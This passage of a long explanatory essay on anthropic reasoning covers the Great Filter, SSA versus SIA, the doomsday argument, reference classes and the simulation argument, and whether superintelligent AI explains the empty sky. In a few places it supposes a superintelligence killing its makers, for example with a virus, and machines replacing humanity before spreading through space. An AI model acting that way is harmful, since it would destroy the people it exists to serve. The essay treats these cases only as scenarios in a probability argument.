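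Garrett infers that a civilisation sends out detectable radio signals for only about 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime, $L$, into the Drake equation with values for the other factors that he calls optimistic:

$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L.$$

This gives one or two civilisations transmitting in the galaxy at any time, few enough for radio searches to miss.

A short lifetime explains the lack of radio signals much better than it explains the lack of expansion. Garrett's figures imply one new civilisation per century, or around 100 million over ten billion years. If only one in a million of them had left behind machines that spread, there would have been about 100 such expansions in our galaxy. For his filter to explain the lack of expansion, the machines have to disappear or stay where they were built in practically every case.

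A nuclear war might destroy the machines along with their makers, and Garrett's conclusion refers to the end of both. But a superintelligence that killed its makers with a virus would survive them, and he gives no reason why it should then die out. He also says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of any visible galaxy-wide civilisation as further evidence that a filter stops civilisations within a few centuries. It may be, but it is also evidence against AI being that filter, because machines that outlived their makers could have spread.

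Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises this objection that the 100 to 200 years may apply to the biological makers but not to the machines that replace them. One reader finds it illogical that Garrett expects AI to help people explore space but not to explore it without them. Another doubts that settling other planets would offer much protection, because a superintelligence could reach a colony before the settlers did.

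### Could the machines go unseen?

The visibility argument fails if machines usually don't spread through space. An AI might care only about its own internal state, which AI researchers call wireheading, and have little reason to go to distant stars. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post from before Garrett's and Bailey's papers, suggests that designers would normally build in limits on time, space and energy, so that a machine told to make paperclips would stop long before it had used up every planet.

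*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses Popov's stronger claim (2026) that the urge to expand comes from human concerns with prestige, which a rational AI wouldn't share. The paper accepts this account of human motives but argues that what is rational depends on one's goals. A machine that wants to preserve knowledge, observe rare biospheres or reduce its risk of destruction has good reason to send out at least a few quiet probes.

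Either way, there would be too many exceptions. If 99% of AIs stayed at home, a galaxy with Garrett's 100 million civilisations would still have produced a million that didn't. A physical obstacle to interstellar travel would have fewer exceptions. One reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggests that the smallest self-sufficient industrial system might be too large to fit in a starship, so that civilisations spread only as far as spare parts can be delivered. This would keep us from seeing AIs that had killed their makers, but it would hide any surviving makers just as well, so we wouldn't need AI to explain the silence.

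Machines might also expand without our noticing. Readers replying to *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a 2026 essay, point out that astronomers have searched little of the sky in detail. The best catalogue of individual stars covers about 1% of those in the Milky Way, and dust hides most of the others. A shell of machinery around a star, known as a Dyson sphere, would absorb the starlight and give off heat, but dedicated surveys have examined only tens of thousands of candidates. The author answers that a Dyson sphere has to radiate nearly as much energy as its star, and that astronomers know where the dust is because it blocks many stars at once.

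So a few thousand Dyson spheres could easily have escaped notice. Machines that had converted most of a galaxy would be much harder to miss, and in our own galaxy they would also have had to leave the Earth alone. In more exotic proposals from the same discussion, machines compute inside black holes or with dark matter. These proposals can't be ruled out, but nobody has shown that they are possible. For any one of them to explain why we see no such machines, nearly all expanding machines would have to choose it.

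A third possibility, which Hanson's model of expanding civilisations also uses, is that the machines travel so fast that hardly anyone sees them coming. A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* calculates that machines crossing the galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive only 100 years after the light from their departure. A young civilisation might go from its first radio telescopes to a singularity in less than 200 years, so it would be unlikely to see the machines before they arrived.

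The effect depends strongly on speed. If expanders appear at a steady rate and travel at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, then about $1-v^3$ of those whose light has reached us have not yet arrived. That share is 99.9% at a tenth of light speed, 27% at nine tenths and 0.3% at 99.9%. Very slow machines might also go unseen because they never get far from home, so those at intermediate speeds should be the easiest to spot.

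Other readers doubt that machines could travel at 99.9% of light speed, since dust would batter them and they would need a way to stop. Another objection is that if civilisations were common and their machines did spread this fast, the machines would have taken most of the available planets long ago. Most civilisations that saw an empty sky would then have appeared earlier in cosmic history than ours did. The reader who proposed fast machines replies that a typical young civilisation would still see an empty sky, but he admits that our own date is worrying. It is uncertain whether we are late, since we are early in Hanson's model.

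If expanders travel at high speeds, hardly anybody sees them, so seeing none is weak evidence. The remaining evidence is that none have reached us, and its strength depends on the sampling rule. Under SIA, as in Olson and Ord's model, it counts against universes where machines fill space early. Someone who reasons as if drawn at random from only those observers who see an empty sky learns little from it.

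### Are absent catastrophes a reason for comfort?

Some people have gone further and inferred that AI is less dangerous to us than it seems. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that if life isn't unique to the Earth, even one other technological civilisation might have left visible traces. We see no sign of machines remaking galaxies, so unfriendly AI may not be the risk we should worry about most.

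In the comments, one reader defends the narrower claim that an AI spreading at a good fraction of the speed of light can't be a large part of a late filter, because it would be easy to see from elsewhere. By contrast, the reader says, nanotechnology that destroyed everything on one planet would be hard to see. Another reader agrees but thinks we learn little from this if intelligence is probably rare anyway, and illustrates the point with invented probabilities.

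| Possibility | Beforehand | After seeing an empty sky | After also applying SIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence is common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Intelligence is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is common but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is rare | 70% | 87.5% | About 0% |

Without the self-indication assumption (SIA), an empty sky mainly makes it more likely that intelligence is rare. If it is rare, we can't learn from the sky how dangerous AI is, because there have been no other transitions to observe. With SIA, rarity is no longer a likely explanation for the empty sky, and the danger of self-destruction looks much greater.

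The 2026 essay *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* rests on two rules of thumb. The first is that trends tend to continue, so a hostile AI that kept growing would eventually use enough energy for distant astronomers to see a star dim, brighten or disappear. The second is the Copernican principle that humanity is not special, so whatever could happen here has probably happened in many other places. The group of galaxies around our own has more than a trillion stars, many as old as the Sun. If fast expanders had arisen there before the last 0.1% of the universe's history, the essay argues, they would already have reached us. It concludes that something stops growth before it becomes visible from afar, probably within another five to seven orders of magnitude in energy use, beyond the seven or so by which humanity's use has already grown.

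Those who replied dispute the second rule. We see no hostile AIs, but we also see no civilisations that survived building an AI. One reader calls it cherry-picking to use the first fact as evidence and ignore the second. The Copernican principle is a reasonable starting point, but an empty sky may be evidence that other planets aren't like ours, and we could be the first civilisation in the region.

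Bailey uses the same principle to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He looks for a filter in our future partly because an early filter would make the Earth unusual. But as with the fossil record, anyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding ourselves on one is no evidence that such planets are common, unless we adopt SIA or something like it.

The essay concedes that we may be unique and that civilisations may destroy themselves before becoming visible. But it argues that an AI is unlikely to take over the Earth and then stop, because it would have to stop in the short time before its effects became visible. This is a fair point if the universe has many civilisations, but if ours is the only one, the sky would look the same to us now even if an AI later took over the Earth and kept growing for billions of years.

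### What each kind of evidence does to the five outcomes

The table shows how each kind of evidence changes our estimate of the share of civilisations that meet each of the five outcomes. In the SSA column, the reference class includes everyone, machines included. The first SIA column assumes we know how many civilisations reach our stage, while the last column treats that number as unknown. The empty-sky column assumes we know that civilisations are common.

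| Outcome | Visible from afar? | Many observers? | SSA and birth rank | SIA and birth rank | Empty sky | SIA and empty sky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early end | No | No | Up | No change | Up | Up |
| Fatal singularity | No | No | Up | No change | Up | Up |
| Machine succession | Yes, if the machines spread | Yes, if machines count | Down | No change | Down | Down |
| Surviving makers | Yes, if they spread | Yes | Down | No change | Down | Down |
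| Quiet survival | No | More than an early end, far fewer than expansion | Down, but less than for expansion | No change | Up | Up |

Neither the empty sky nor a birth rank can distinguish an early end from a fatal singularity, since the two have the same entry in every column of the table. Machine succession and surviving makers also have matching entries, but only because the table counts machines as observers. Grace points out that if machines don't count, SSA makes machine succession more likely.

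The title of her post is easy to misunderstand. Under SIA, her late-filter argument makes it much less likely that an AI from Earth will fill the universe, but it also makes peaceful expansion less likely. Outcomes that are invisible from a distance become more likely, including one where a singularity kills everyone and the machines then break down.

### How deadly does a Great Filter have to be?

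A late filter has to stop nearly every civilisation. Bostrom, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008), excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes because some civilisations would escape them by luck and could then spread.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) assumes that the visible universe has about $10^{24}$ stars. If every star had a civilisation, a filter acting alone would have to stop nearly every one, letting through no more than about one in $10^{24}$. In one of the paper's examples, half of the remaining civilisations stop communicating every 700 years, a risk of about 0.1% a year. After 80 halvings, or 56,000 years, only about one in $10^{24}$ is left.

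A modest risk can therefore add up to a Great Filter, but only if civilisations stay exposed to it for tens of thousands of years without spreading out of its reach. A singularity with a 50% chance of killing everyone would account for only one of the 80 halvings. A 10% chance would account for less than a twentieth of one of the 24 orders of magnitude, and a 99% chance for only two of them. Of the 100 million civilisations that Garrett's figures imply, 90 million would survive a 10% risk, 50 million a 50% risk and a million a 99% risk.

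All three risks are appalling by any ordinary standard. Lewis gives an example in which a planet has one chance in a googol ($10^{100}$) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has one chance in ten of getting through an intelligence explosion safely. AI would then contribute almost nothing to the Great Filter, yet we would still have a 90% chance of disaster.

Lewis nonetheless thinks an empty sky should substantially reduce the share of existential risk we attribute to AI. This follows if we have independent reasons to think civilisations are common, and if we think those that avoid hostile machines usually survive quietly or die of something else. If we think civilisations are rare, or that those that keep control of their machines would expand as visibly as hostile machines would, an empty sky gives us no reason to change our estimate of the danger from AI.

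## Do the minds made after a singularity belong in the count?

In machine succession, machines replace their makers and multiply. An early birth rank is evidence against this only if those machines belong to our reference class. If they don't, the count stops at the last human birth, and the doomsday argument could be right about the number of humans even if machine minds filled the galaxy.

The table applies SSA to four futures that start with equal probabilities. The totals are illustrative.

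| Future | Humans | Machine minds | Probability if machines count | Probability if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything ends soon | 200 billion | None | 99.7% | 47.6% |
| Machines replace us | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 0.1% | 47.6% |
| We live alongside machines | 2 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Humans spread without machine minds | 200 trillion | None | 0.1% | 0.05% |

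If machines count, any future with trillions of them is unlikely, whether or not they are friendly. An essay on the website Edge treats humans and machines as a single collection of intelligent beings, and argues that we are unlikely to be among the first 0.1% of them. It concludes that humans are unlikely to last for many millions of years, with or without thinking machines, and that a much larger civilisation of machines is unlikely to replace us.

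If machines don't count, being replaced by them is as likely as the end of everything. Bostrom still writes in his *FAQ* that we should hope for a narrow reference class, since doomsday could then mean that we change into something more advanced. That is limited comfort, because the calculation would be the same if the machines killed us.

A narrow class also lets machines apply the doomsday argument to themselves. The forum post *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument* points out that an AI might find itself exceptionally early in the sequence of AIs if their numbers keep growing. If conscious machines formed a separate class, the thousandth could conclude with 95% confidence that there would never be more than 20,000 of them. It would be badly wrong if conscious machines became numerous, just as the earliest humans would have been if they had used the same argument.

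### Weighing minds by their size

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) puts every conscious being in the reference class. He then has to explain why we are humans rather than other animals, since a random draw from all conscious beings would hardly ever pick a human.

His solution is to give larger minds more weight. Under his "super-strong self-sampling assumption", we reason as if our present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments, with each moment's chance proportional to the amount of conscious experience in it. Human experience could then be typical even though humans are rare. Pereira compares this to the surface of the Earth, which is mostly water even though there are more countries than oceans. The weighting also avoids a sudden jump when consciousness first appears, because a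 barely conscious animal gets very little weight instead of as much as a person.

Bostrom had raised a similar possibility in a footnote to *Observation Selection Theory*, the chapter of *Anthropic Bias* that sets out his own theory. He wondered whether clearer or more intense moments should be more likely to be drawn, but didn't pursue the idea.

Pereira defines a superintelligent AI, following the philosopher David Chalmers, as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

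1. If we create one such AI, then we or our machines will create many.
2. If there are many, they will account for most conscious experience.
3. Our own minds should be fairly typical of conscious experience, so such AIs probably don't account for most of it.

He concludes that we will probably not create one. The same conclusion would apply to a single enormous AI, since it could have as much experience as many smaller ones.

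Suppose that humans and animals have equal amounts of experience in total, and that superintelligent AIs would have 1,998 times as much as humans. Half of all experience would be human if the AIs never existed, but only one part in 2,000 if they did. If we start with even odds that the AIs will exist, the observation that our own experience is human changes the odds to 1,000 to 1 against.

Pereira also needs the weighting because animals would otherwise far outnumber the machines. By the estimate used earlier, some 100 million billion mammals have lived in the past ten million years. If each counts as much as a person, adding 200 trillion machine minds increases the total by only 0.2%, so our being human is almost no evidence against their existence.

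For human experience to equal that of all those mammals, the average human life would have to contain about a million times as much experience as the average mammal's. Longer lives account for part of that factor, but the rest would have to come from the size of our minds. Pereira leaves open whether the difference is large enough. He suggests measuring it with integrated information theory, which assigns each system a number, Φ, for its amount of consciousness. That would work only if the theory were right and somebody could calculate Φ for a whole brain.

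### Could superintelligence exist without experience?

Pereira's second premise fails if the machines aren't conscious. He considers the best-known argument that digital computers can't be conscious, which is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering questions written in Chinese. The answers convince people outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person understands none of what they say. Searle concludes that a computer, which also follows rules for handling symbols, understands nothing.

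Pereira replies that a brain understands things even though its individual neurons don't, so the room as a whole might understand Chinese. He adds that Searle accepts that the brain is a kind of machine, so even if Searle is right about digital computers, people might build a conscious superintelligence that works more like a brain.

This is a reasonable defence of the possibility of conscious machines. But an unconscious superintelligence may also be possible, and our being human is no evidence against one. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist, and think it equally likely to be conscious or unconscious if it does. With the same factor of 1,000, the chance of a conscious superintelligence falls from 25% to 0.03%, but the overall chance of superintelligence falls only from 50% to 33%. If we were instead 90% sure that any superintelligence would be conscious,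 the chance of superintelligence would fall to 9%.

Pereira says his conclusion applies to intelligent species throughout the universe, so the size of the effect also depends on what we believe about other civilisations. If we knew that half of them build conscious superintelligence, our chance of doing so would still be 50%. If instead we thought every share from 0% to 100% was equally likely, and such machines multiplied a civilisation's experience by a million, the formula of Gerig and colleagues would give us a 7% chance of building them. That is consistent with Pereira's "probably not", but much higher than one in a million.

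He also uses the weighting to predict that human-level intelligence evolves fairly often on planets with animals. If it were very rare, nearly all experience in the universe would belong to animals, and we would be unlikely to find ourselves human. The prediction makes the Great Filter unlikely to lie between animals and people. If animals are common in the universe, the absence of visible civilisations is then a reason to expect the filter to come after that step, as it is under SIA.

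Pereira also infers that we are less likely to create human-level AI, because AI progress might stop before or after that point. Similarly, learning that a road is less than 100 miles long lowers the chance that it is at least 10 miles long. He accepts that the chance of human-level AI could still be above 50%.

A more basic objection is that perhaps we could not have been machines, just as a sheep could not have been a cow. Pereira, like Brewer and colleagues, treats the random draw only as a method of reasoning. For example, if 95% of people have one variant of a gene and you don't know which you have, it is sensible to be 95% confident that you have the common one.

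To defend including people who don't exist yet, he uses Leslie's example of emeralds handed out in two different centuries. But *Antropocentric Bias*, a philosophy paper, replaces the people with coloured balls and finds that the intuition still holds. If you have a green ball and don't know whether it came from a small group or a large one, the large group is still the better guess. So the example may show only that ordinary counting works. It also fixes the number of emeralds in advance, but the number of future minds isn't fixed.

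### How far does the reference class extend?

Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* quotes Leslie as expecting humanity, if it survived, to continue "in evolutionary much modified form". Leslie counted these descendants when he judged that their existence would make him an unusually early human. Writers already disagreed in the 1990s about whether the reference class can include machines. In a 1998 message headed *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, Bostrom wrote that if biological and "postbio" minds belong to the same class, finding oneself biological suggests that postbio minds don't vastly outnumber biological ones. He suspected that this conclusion might be avoidable if the two kinds of mind were fundamentally different. Hanson objected to putting them in the same class.

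In another message, *Re: Doomsday Closing Argument*, Bostrom gave further reasons for excluding things that aren't observers. He argued that if you had been equally likely to be a grain of sand, it would be extremely surprising that you were an observer. It would also be unclear what to count as one member, since the bacteria in your body might be separate members or merely parts of you. He thought that perhaps the biggest philosophical problem left in this kind of reasoning was whether posthumans belonged.

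The argument about sand has the same form as Pereira's argument about AI. In each case, if the grains of sand or the machine minds were numerous and belonged to our class, we would probably be among them. We know that sand is numerous, so we conclude that it doesn't belong. We don't know whether machine minds will ever be numerous, so we could conclude either that they won't be or that they don't belong, and we can't tell which from the fact that we are human.

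Bostrom's theory lets a person's reference class change from one moment to the next, and gives him some freedom to choose it. Before the lights come on, the man in the dark room doesn't know whether there is a second man with a white beard, and his class includes everyone else in the dark. Once he has seen his black beard, he can choose a class made up only of moments in which somebody knows he has a black beard. Everyone in that class sees a black beard whether the coin fell heads or tails, so seeing one is no longer evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

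This gives the same answer as SIA without favouring larger populations, and it can block the doomsday argument in the same way.

### Why the class can't be as narrow as possible

If the class included only moments that feel exactly like one's own, ordinary observations would stop counting as evidence in a very large universe, as in Srednicki and Hartle's example of the red and blue cycles. Bostrom makes the same point with the radiation left over from the early universe, whose temperature astronomers measure at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A few deluded observers would get that result even if the true figure were 3.1, so if the class contained only people who measure 2.7, the measurement wouldn't favour either figure.

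He also gives a smaller example, with three people in three rooms and two equally probable theories. On the first theory, two of the people have black beards, and on the second, only one does. You find that your beard is black. That should raise the probability of the first theory to 2/3, but if your class contains only people with black beards, it stays at 1/2.

The *FAQ* gives another example of a class that is too narrow. A gifted one-year-old might reason that she is probably not in the first fortieth of her life and so is unlikely to reach 40. Bostrom answers that her class must include moments from other people's lives as well as her own, which removes the paradox.

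A reference class that includes every observer leads back to the doomsday argument, and to the conclusion that Adam should expect a wounded deer. Bostrom thinks these results are a good reason to prefer a narrower class, although he allows that someone could accept them. Between the two extremes, he requires only that the boundary not depend on arbitrary differences. He suspects that the choice will always be partly personal, as it is when reasonable people choose different priors.

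The comparison with priors is not entirely convincing. A prior expresses a belief about how the world is likely to be, and we can use facts to argue about it. But two people could agree on every fact about future machines, including how they think and what they feel, and still disagree about whether to include them in the reference class. It is hard to see what further discovery could show that one of them was wrong.

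Bostrom considers one possible rule, which is to reason in whatever way maximises the expected fraction of its followers who are right. But calculating that fraction requires probabilities for how many people there will be, and those probabilities depend on the choice of reference class. It also requires deciding who is following the same rule. According to *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom told the critics Korb and Oliver that the problem was still unsolved and "a serious one for the doomsayer".

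It may not even be clear what counts as one observer. The essay *Anthropics without Reference Classes* suggests that the idea of a "set of observers" may be more suspect than the arbitrary choice of a reference class. Machine minds make the problem harder. Bostrom suggests that a mind running on a faster computer should count for more, because it has more experience in the same time. A thousand copies of a mind might then count the same as one copy running a thousand times as fast, although counting individuals would give a thousand observers in the first case and one in the second.

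In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book, Bostrom proposes trusting an argument more if it works for every reasonable choice of reference class. The temperature measurement passes this test, since even a class slightly wider than the narrowest gives the right answer. The doomsday argument does badly because it requires future minds to share our class even if they have different beliefs and concerns and run on different hardware, which Bostrom calls a very strong assumption. He concludes that nobody is obliged to accept it.

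Bostrom notes, however, that the doomsday argument gives stronger grounds for doubting that vast numbers of people will exist in states much like ours than for doubting that humanity will continue in any form. Our birth rank is therefore better evidence against trillions of ordinary humans than against trillions of machine minds.

### Simulated people who seem to live early

The count might have to include some minds made after a singularity. If a later civilisation simulated its ancestors as conscious people with experiences just like ours, even the narrowest reference class would include them, and we might be simulated ourselves.

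Bostrom's simulation argument concerns this possibility. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* dates its publication to 2003, after a draft had circulated for a couple of years. Let $f_p$ be the fraction of civilisations that reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have enough computing power to simulate whole histories like ours. Let $N$ be the average number of such histories that each of them runs. For every original history there are then $f_p N$ simulated ones. If a simulated history contains as many people as an original one, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

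$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_p N}{f_p N + 1}.$$

Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand reaches this stage, but each that does runs a million histories. Then $f_p N$ is 1,000, and

$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{0.001 \times 10^6}{0.001 \times 10^6 + 1} = \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 99.9\%.$$

Someone who knew these figures and had no other evidence about whether they were simulated should be 99.9% confident that they were. The share is below one half only if $f_p N$ is less than 1.

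| Fraction that reach the stage | Average histories run by each | Simulated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |

Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach the posthuman stage, almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of their past, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. The argument doesn't establish how probable each of these is.

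It therefore can't show by itself that few civilisations survive a singularity. Even if we learned that at most 1% of people like us are simulated, we would know only that the product $f_p N$ is at most about 0.01. It could be that one civilisation in 100 reaches the posthuman stage and those that do run one simulation each on average, or that they all reach it and hardly any are interested in simulating their ancestors. Machines that had replaced their makers might or might not be interested, for reasons we can't guess.

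The formula also assumes that original histories are no more populous than simulated ones. Suppose civilisations that never reach the posthuman stage survive by sustainable farming and each contain 14 trillion people over their whole history, while each simulated history contains 117 billion. With $f_p N$ equal to 1,000, the simulated share falls from 99.9% to about 89%. Taking our birth rank into account removes the effect of population size, because each history that reaches our rank contains only one person with it. If all the simulated histories get that far, 99.9% of the people who seem to have our rank are simulated.

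Simulations also weaken the universal doomsday argument. Suppose a large civilisation has a million times as many observers as a small one, and 1% of the large civilisation's observers are simulated people who seem to live as early as we do. If every civilisation grows large, the chance of seeming to be early is about 1% instead of one in a million. Under SSA, our apparent position would still count against such a universe, but only by a factor of 100.

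Pereira doubts that this escape from his own argument works. A computer running a simulation can't perform more operations than it could otherwise, so simulated people compete for computing power with superintelligent AIs. A computer also can't simulate the room it is in at full speed and in full detail, because the simulated room would have to contain the same computer running the same simulation. He expects each simulation within a simulation to have fewer minds than the simulation containing it.

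This objection works better against the claim that people like us dominate all experience than against Bostrom's argument. Bostrom compares simulated people only with the people in original histories, not with the superintelligences that run the simulations. A mature civilisation might need only a small share of its computing power to simulate its ancestors many times over, without simulating its own computers. Pereira accepts that a simulation could contain more minds than the world outside it, but thinks those minds would probably have surroundings with little detail, and sees no sign that ours are like that.

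### Do simulations remove the late filter?

Grace argued that SIA favours a late filter because a late filter allows more civilisations to reach our stage. But if civilisations can simulate people at our stage, a universe where many civilisations fail may contain fewer people like us than one where a few succeed. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, develops this reply from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman.

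Xu starts with a simplified form of Grace's argument. Let $p_{\text{develops}}$ be the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and $p_{\text{expands}}$ the chance that such a civilisation spreads between galaxies. Suppose we infer from the empty sky that their product is about $10^{-10}$, and that every order of magnitude for $p_{\text{develops}}$ between $10^{-10}$ and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Then $p_{\text{develops}}$ has a 10% chance of being above 0.1, which would mean that fewer than one civilisation in a billion expands. SIA weights each value's probability by $p_{\text{develops}}$, which raises that 10% to 90%.

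Counting simulated people reverses the comparison. In Xu's example, an expanding civilisation produces, per galaxy, a trillion times as many simulated people in our apparent position as there would be natural ones in a galaxy full of civilisations that never expand. Other things being equal, SIA then favours expansion with simulations over Grace's late filter by a trillion to one. Doubts about whether simulations are possible, or whether simulated people would be conscious, hardly matter, because even if we gave this scenario one chance in a million beforehand, it would end up a million times as likely as the late filter.

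SIA now favours universes where expanding civilisations control nearly all the available resources, since that allows the most simulations. Expansion is fast compared with the time civilisations take to appear, so this requires only about one expanding civilisation in each region that such a civilisation could reach. The number of simulated people is about the same whether these civilisations come from a few planets with good prospects or many with poor prospects. Xu therefore concludes that SIA gives no strong reason to believe in a late filter for civilisations outside simulations, though this doesn't imply that most of them succeed.

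The factor of a trillion is an assumption, and its basis is unclear. Xu refers to the roughly 10 billion people now in our position, which is the population of one planet. A trillion times that is $10^{22}$ simulated people. But the late-filter scenario assumes many civilisations in each galaxy. If there were ten million, each with 10 billion people, a galaxy's simulators would have to produce $10^{29}$ simulated people for the same ratio. A civilisation with the resources of a galaxy may be able to do that, but someone would have to show that it could.

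The simulators also have to choose to simulate people in our position. If they simulated only other species, or only superintelligent minds, those minds wouldn't make our experiences more likely, and SIA would give no extra weight to their universe. Grace's conclusion would hold again if the prior probability of suitable simulations were less than one in a trillion. It is hard to justify that much confidence that nobody will run them, but a factor of a trillion is also a large update to make from the fact that we exist.

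Xu explicitly declines to endorse SIA, but argues that anyone who uses it to infer a late filter has already accepted the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning and has no good reason not to apply it to simulations too. Xu also points out that Neal's method would undermine itself, because it assumes that we have no duplicates but would lead us to expect vast numbers of them.

Even if the reply succeeds, it offers little reassurance about our own future. If we are simulated, the stars we see may not be real, so we can learn much less about the universe outside from their silence. Our civilisation's survival would also depend on how long the simulators keep the program running. They might stop it next year, even if most civilisations outside the simulation survive their singularities.

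## How surprising would it be to live at the time of a singularity?

Even someone who has never thought about birth ranks may find it suspicious that the decisive event of human history should fall in their own lifetime, because that makes their time seem so special. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), Freddie deBoer supposes that humanity lasts 300,000 years in total and that a person lives for at most 100 of them, so a lifetime covers at most one part in 3,000 of human history, or about 0.03%. (He mistakenly writes 0.33%.) He concludes that anyone who expects artificial intelligence to transform civilisation soon is making an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, especially as people like to think that their own times matter.

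The argument is about when a singularity happens. Every civilisation that reaches one has some generation alive at the time. Even if we are very unlikely to be that generation, we can infer little from this about whether our civilisation, or any other, will eventually reach one.

### Years, people or growth

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander replied that the answer depends on what we sample from. Calendar years are the right unit for asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one century as in another. For the greatest playwright in history, it makes more sense to count people, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. For a great invention, Alexander thinks we should count technological growth.

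World output rose from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion during deBoer's life, so about two thirds of all growth measured in dollars happened in that time. But on this measure, a slightly better tractor could count for more than the invention of farming, because modern economies are so much larger. Alexander therefore uses logarithms, which give every doubling the same weight. By his estimates, deBoer's lifetime contains 20% of all growth in output, or 15% of all growth in productivity. The productivity figure is lower because productivity has grown more slowly since the middle of the twentieth century, as deBoer points out.

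Alexander takes 15% as the chance that the most important advance so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime. He then adopts Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubles the 15% and gets about 30%. Strictly, doubling gives the average number of such changes in a lifetime. If a lifetime contains a share $s$ of history and the two changes fall independently, the chance that it contains at least one is

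$$1-(1-s)^2.$$

| Unit | Share of history in one modern lifetime | Chance of at least one of two changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar years | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| People | 7% | 14% |
| Productivity, by logarithm | 15% | 28% |
| Output, by logarithm | 20% | 36% |
| Productivity, by amount | 35% | 58% |
| Output, by amount | 66% | 88% |

The last column varies by a factor of more than 1,000. Calendar years can reasonably be rejected as a measure, because nuclear weapons were less likely to appear in a century of the Stone Age than in the twentieth century. But the remaining answers range from 14% to 88%, and the logarithmic ones depend on where the count starts. If a threefold rise in output is 20% of all growth on a logarithmic scale, the economy has grown by a factor of $3^5$, or 243, since the starting point. Starting from an economy a tenth of that initial size would reduce the 20% to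 14%.

Alexander chose growth as the unit because he believes that technology causes such changes. The belief is sensible, but it comes from knowing some history, so his 30% is more like a rough forecast than a prior based on sampling alone. His estimate also depends on the next lifetime bringing roughly as much growth as the last one.

He is less sure what to think about the end of humanity. If it came tomorrow, 7% of all the people who had ever lived would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes, but he doesn't know how to turn this into a forecast. One way is to use Gott's rule, which gives the 8% chance of extinction by 2100 mentioned earlier, but this estimate has all the weaknesses of Gott's prior.

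### Is our importance evidence that history is short?

How surprising it would be to live at the time of a singularity depends mostly on how many people are born afterwards. The 8.3 billion people now alive would be about 4% of everyone who ever lives if the total were 200 billion, but only 0.004% if it were 200 trillion. So it would be less surprising to live at the time of a singularity that kills everyone than at the time of one followed by trillions of people.

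In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), Andreas Mogensen develops a similar thought into an argument about importance. He defines a person's importance as the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action open to them could make to the value of human history, whether or not they take that action. He adopts the astronomer Carl Sagan's idea that we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but hasn't yet secured its future by spreading to other planets. If so, people today may be able to change the chance of extinction, and nobody who lives later will be able to do anything as important.

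Suppose that 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and that they are the most important people in history however long it lasts. The total number of people is 100 billion if history is short (S) and 100 trillion if it is long (L). Under SSA,

$$\frac{P(\text{important} \mid L)}{P(\text{important} \mid S)} = \frac{10^{10}/10^{14}}{10^{10}/10^{11}} = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

Someone who was 95% confident of a long history should therefore lower their confidence to 1.9%. Learning one's birth rank has the same effect on confidence in these two hypotheses. However, Mogensen rejects the doomsday argument and thinks the objection that defeats it does not defeat this argument.

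Mogensen's reason depends on the order in which we use the evidence. SIA first favours the long history by 1,000 to 1. Then a person notices that they are here now, in a place and time that exactly one person occupies whether history is short or long. Under SSA, this favours the short history by 1,000 to 1 and brings the odds back to where they started. Being here now also implies that the person was born before everyone who exists only if history is long, so learning their exact birth rank later doesn't help them choose between the hypotheses. But they can't infer from being here now that they are important. He concludes that importance is new evidence, and that SIA can't cancel it because we have already used SIA.

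His own numbers don't support the last step. Knowing one's birth rank can make importance redundant as evidence without implying that one is important. Someone who knows that they are among the first 100 billion people has a 10% chance of being important whether history is short or long, because the same 10 billion people are important in both cases and all of them belong to the first 100 billion. Learning that they are important therefore gives them no further evidence about how long history will be. Under SSA, importance and birth rank each give the same factor of 1,000, which we can use only once. Under SIA, that factor cancels whether it comes from importance or birth rank.

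Mogensen also looks for a way to avoid the pessimistic conclusion. Our time might be ordinary because the danger never passes, but a 15% risk of extinction every century would give humanity less than a 50% chance of lasting 450 years. The danger might instead return in the distant future, when the stars burn out. People then would be in as much danger as we are, but they would have far fewer future lives to save, so we would still be unusually important.

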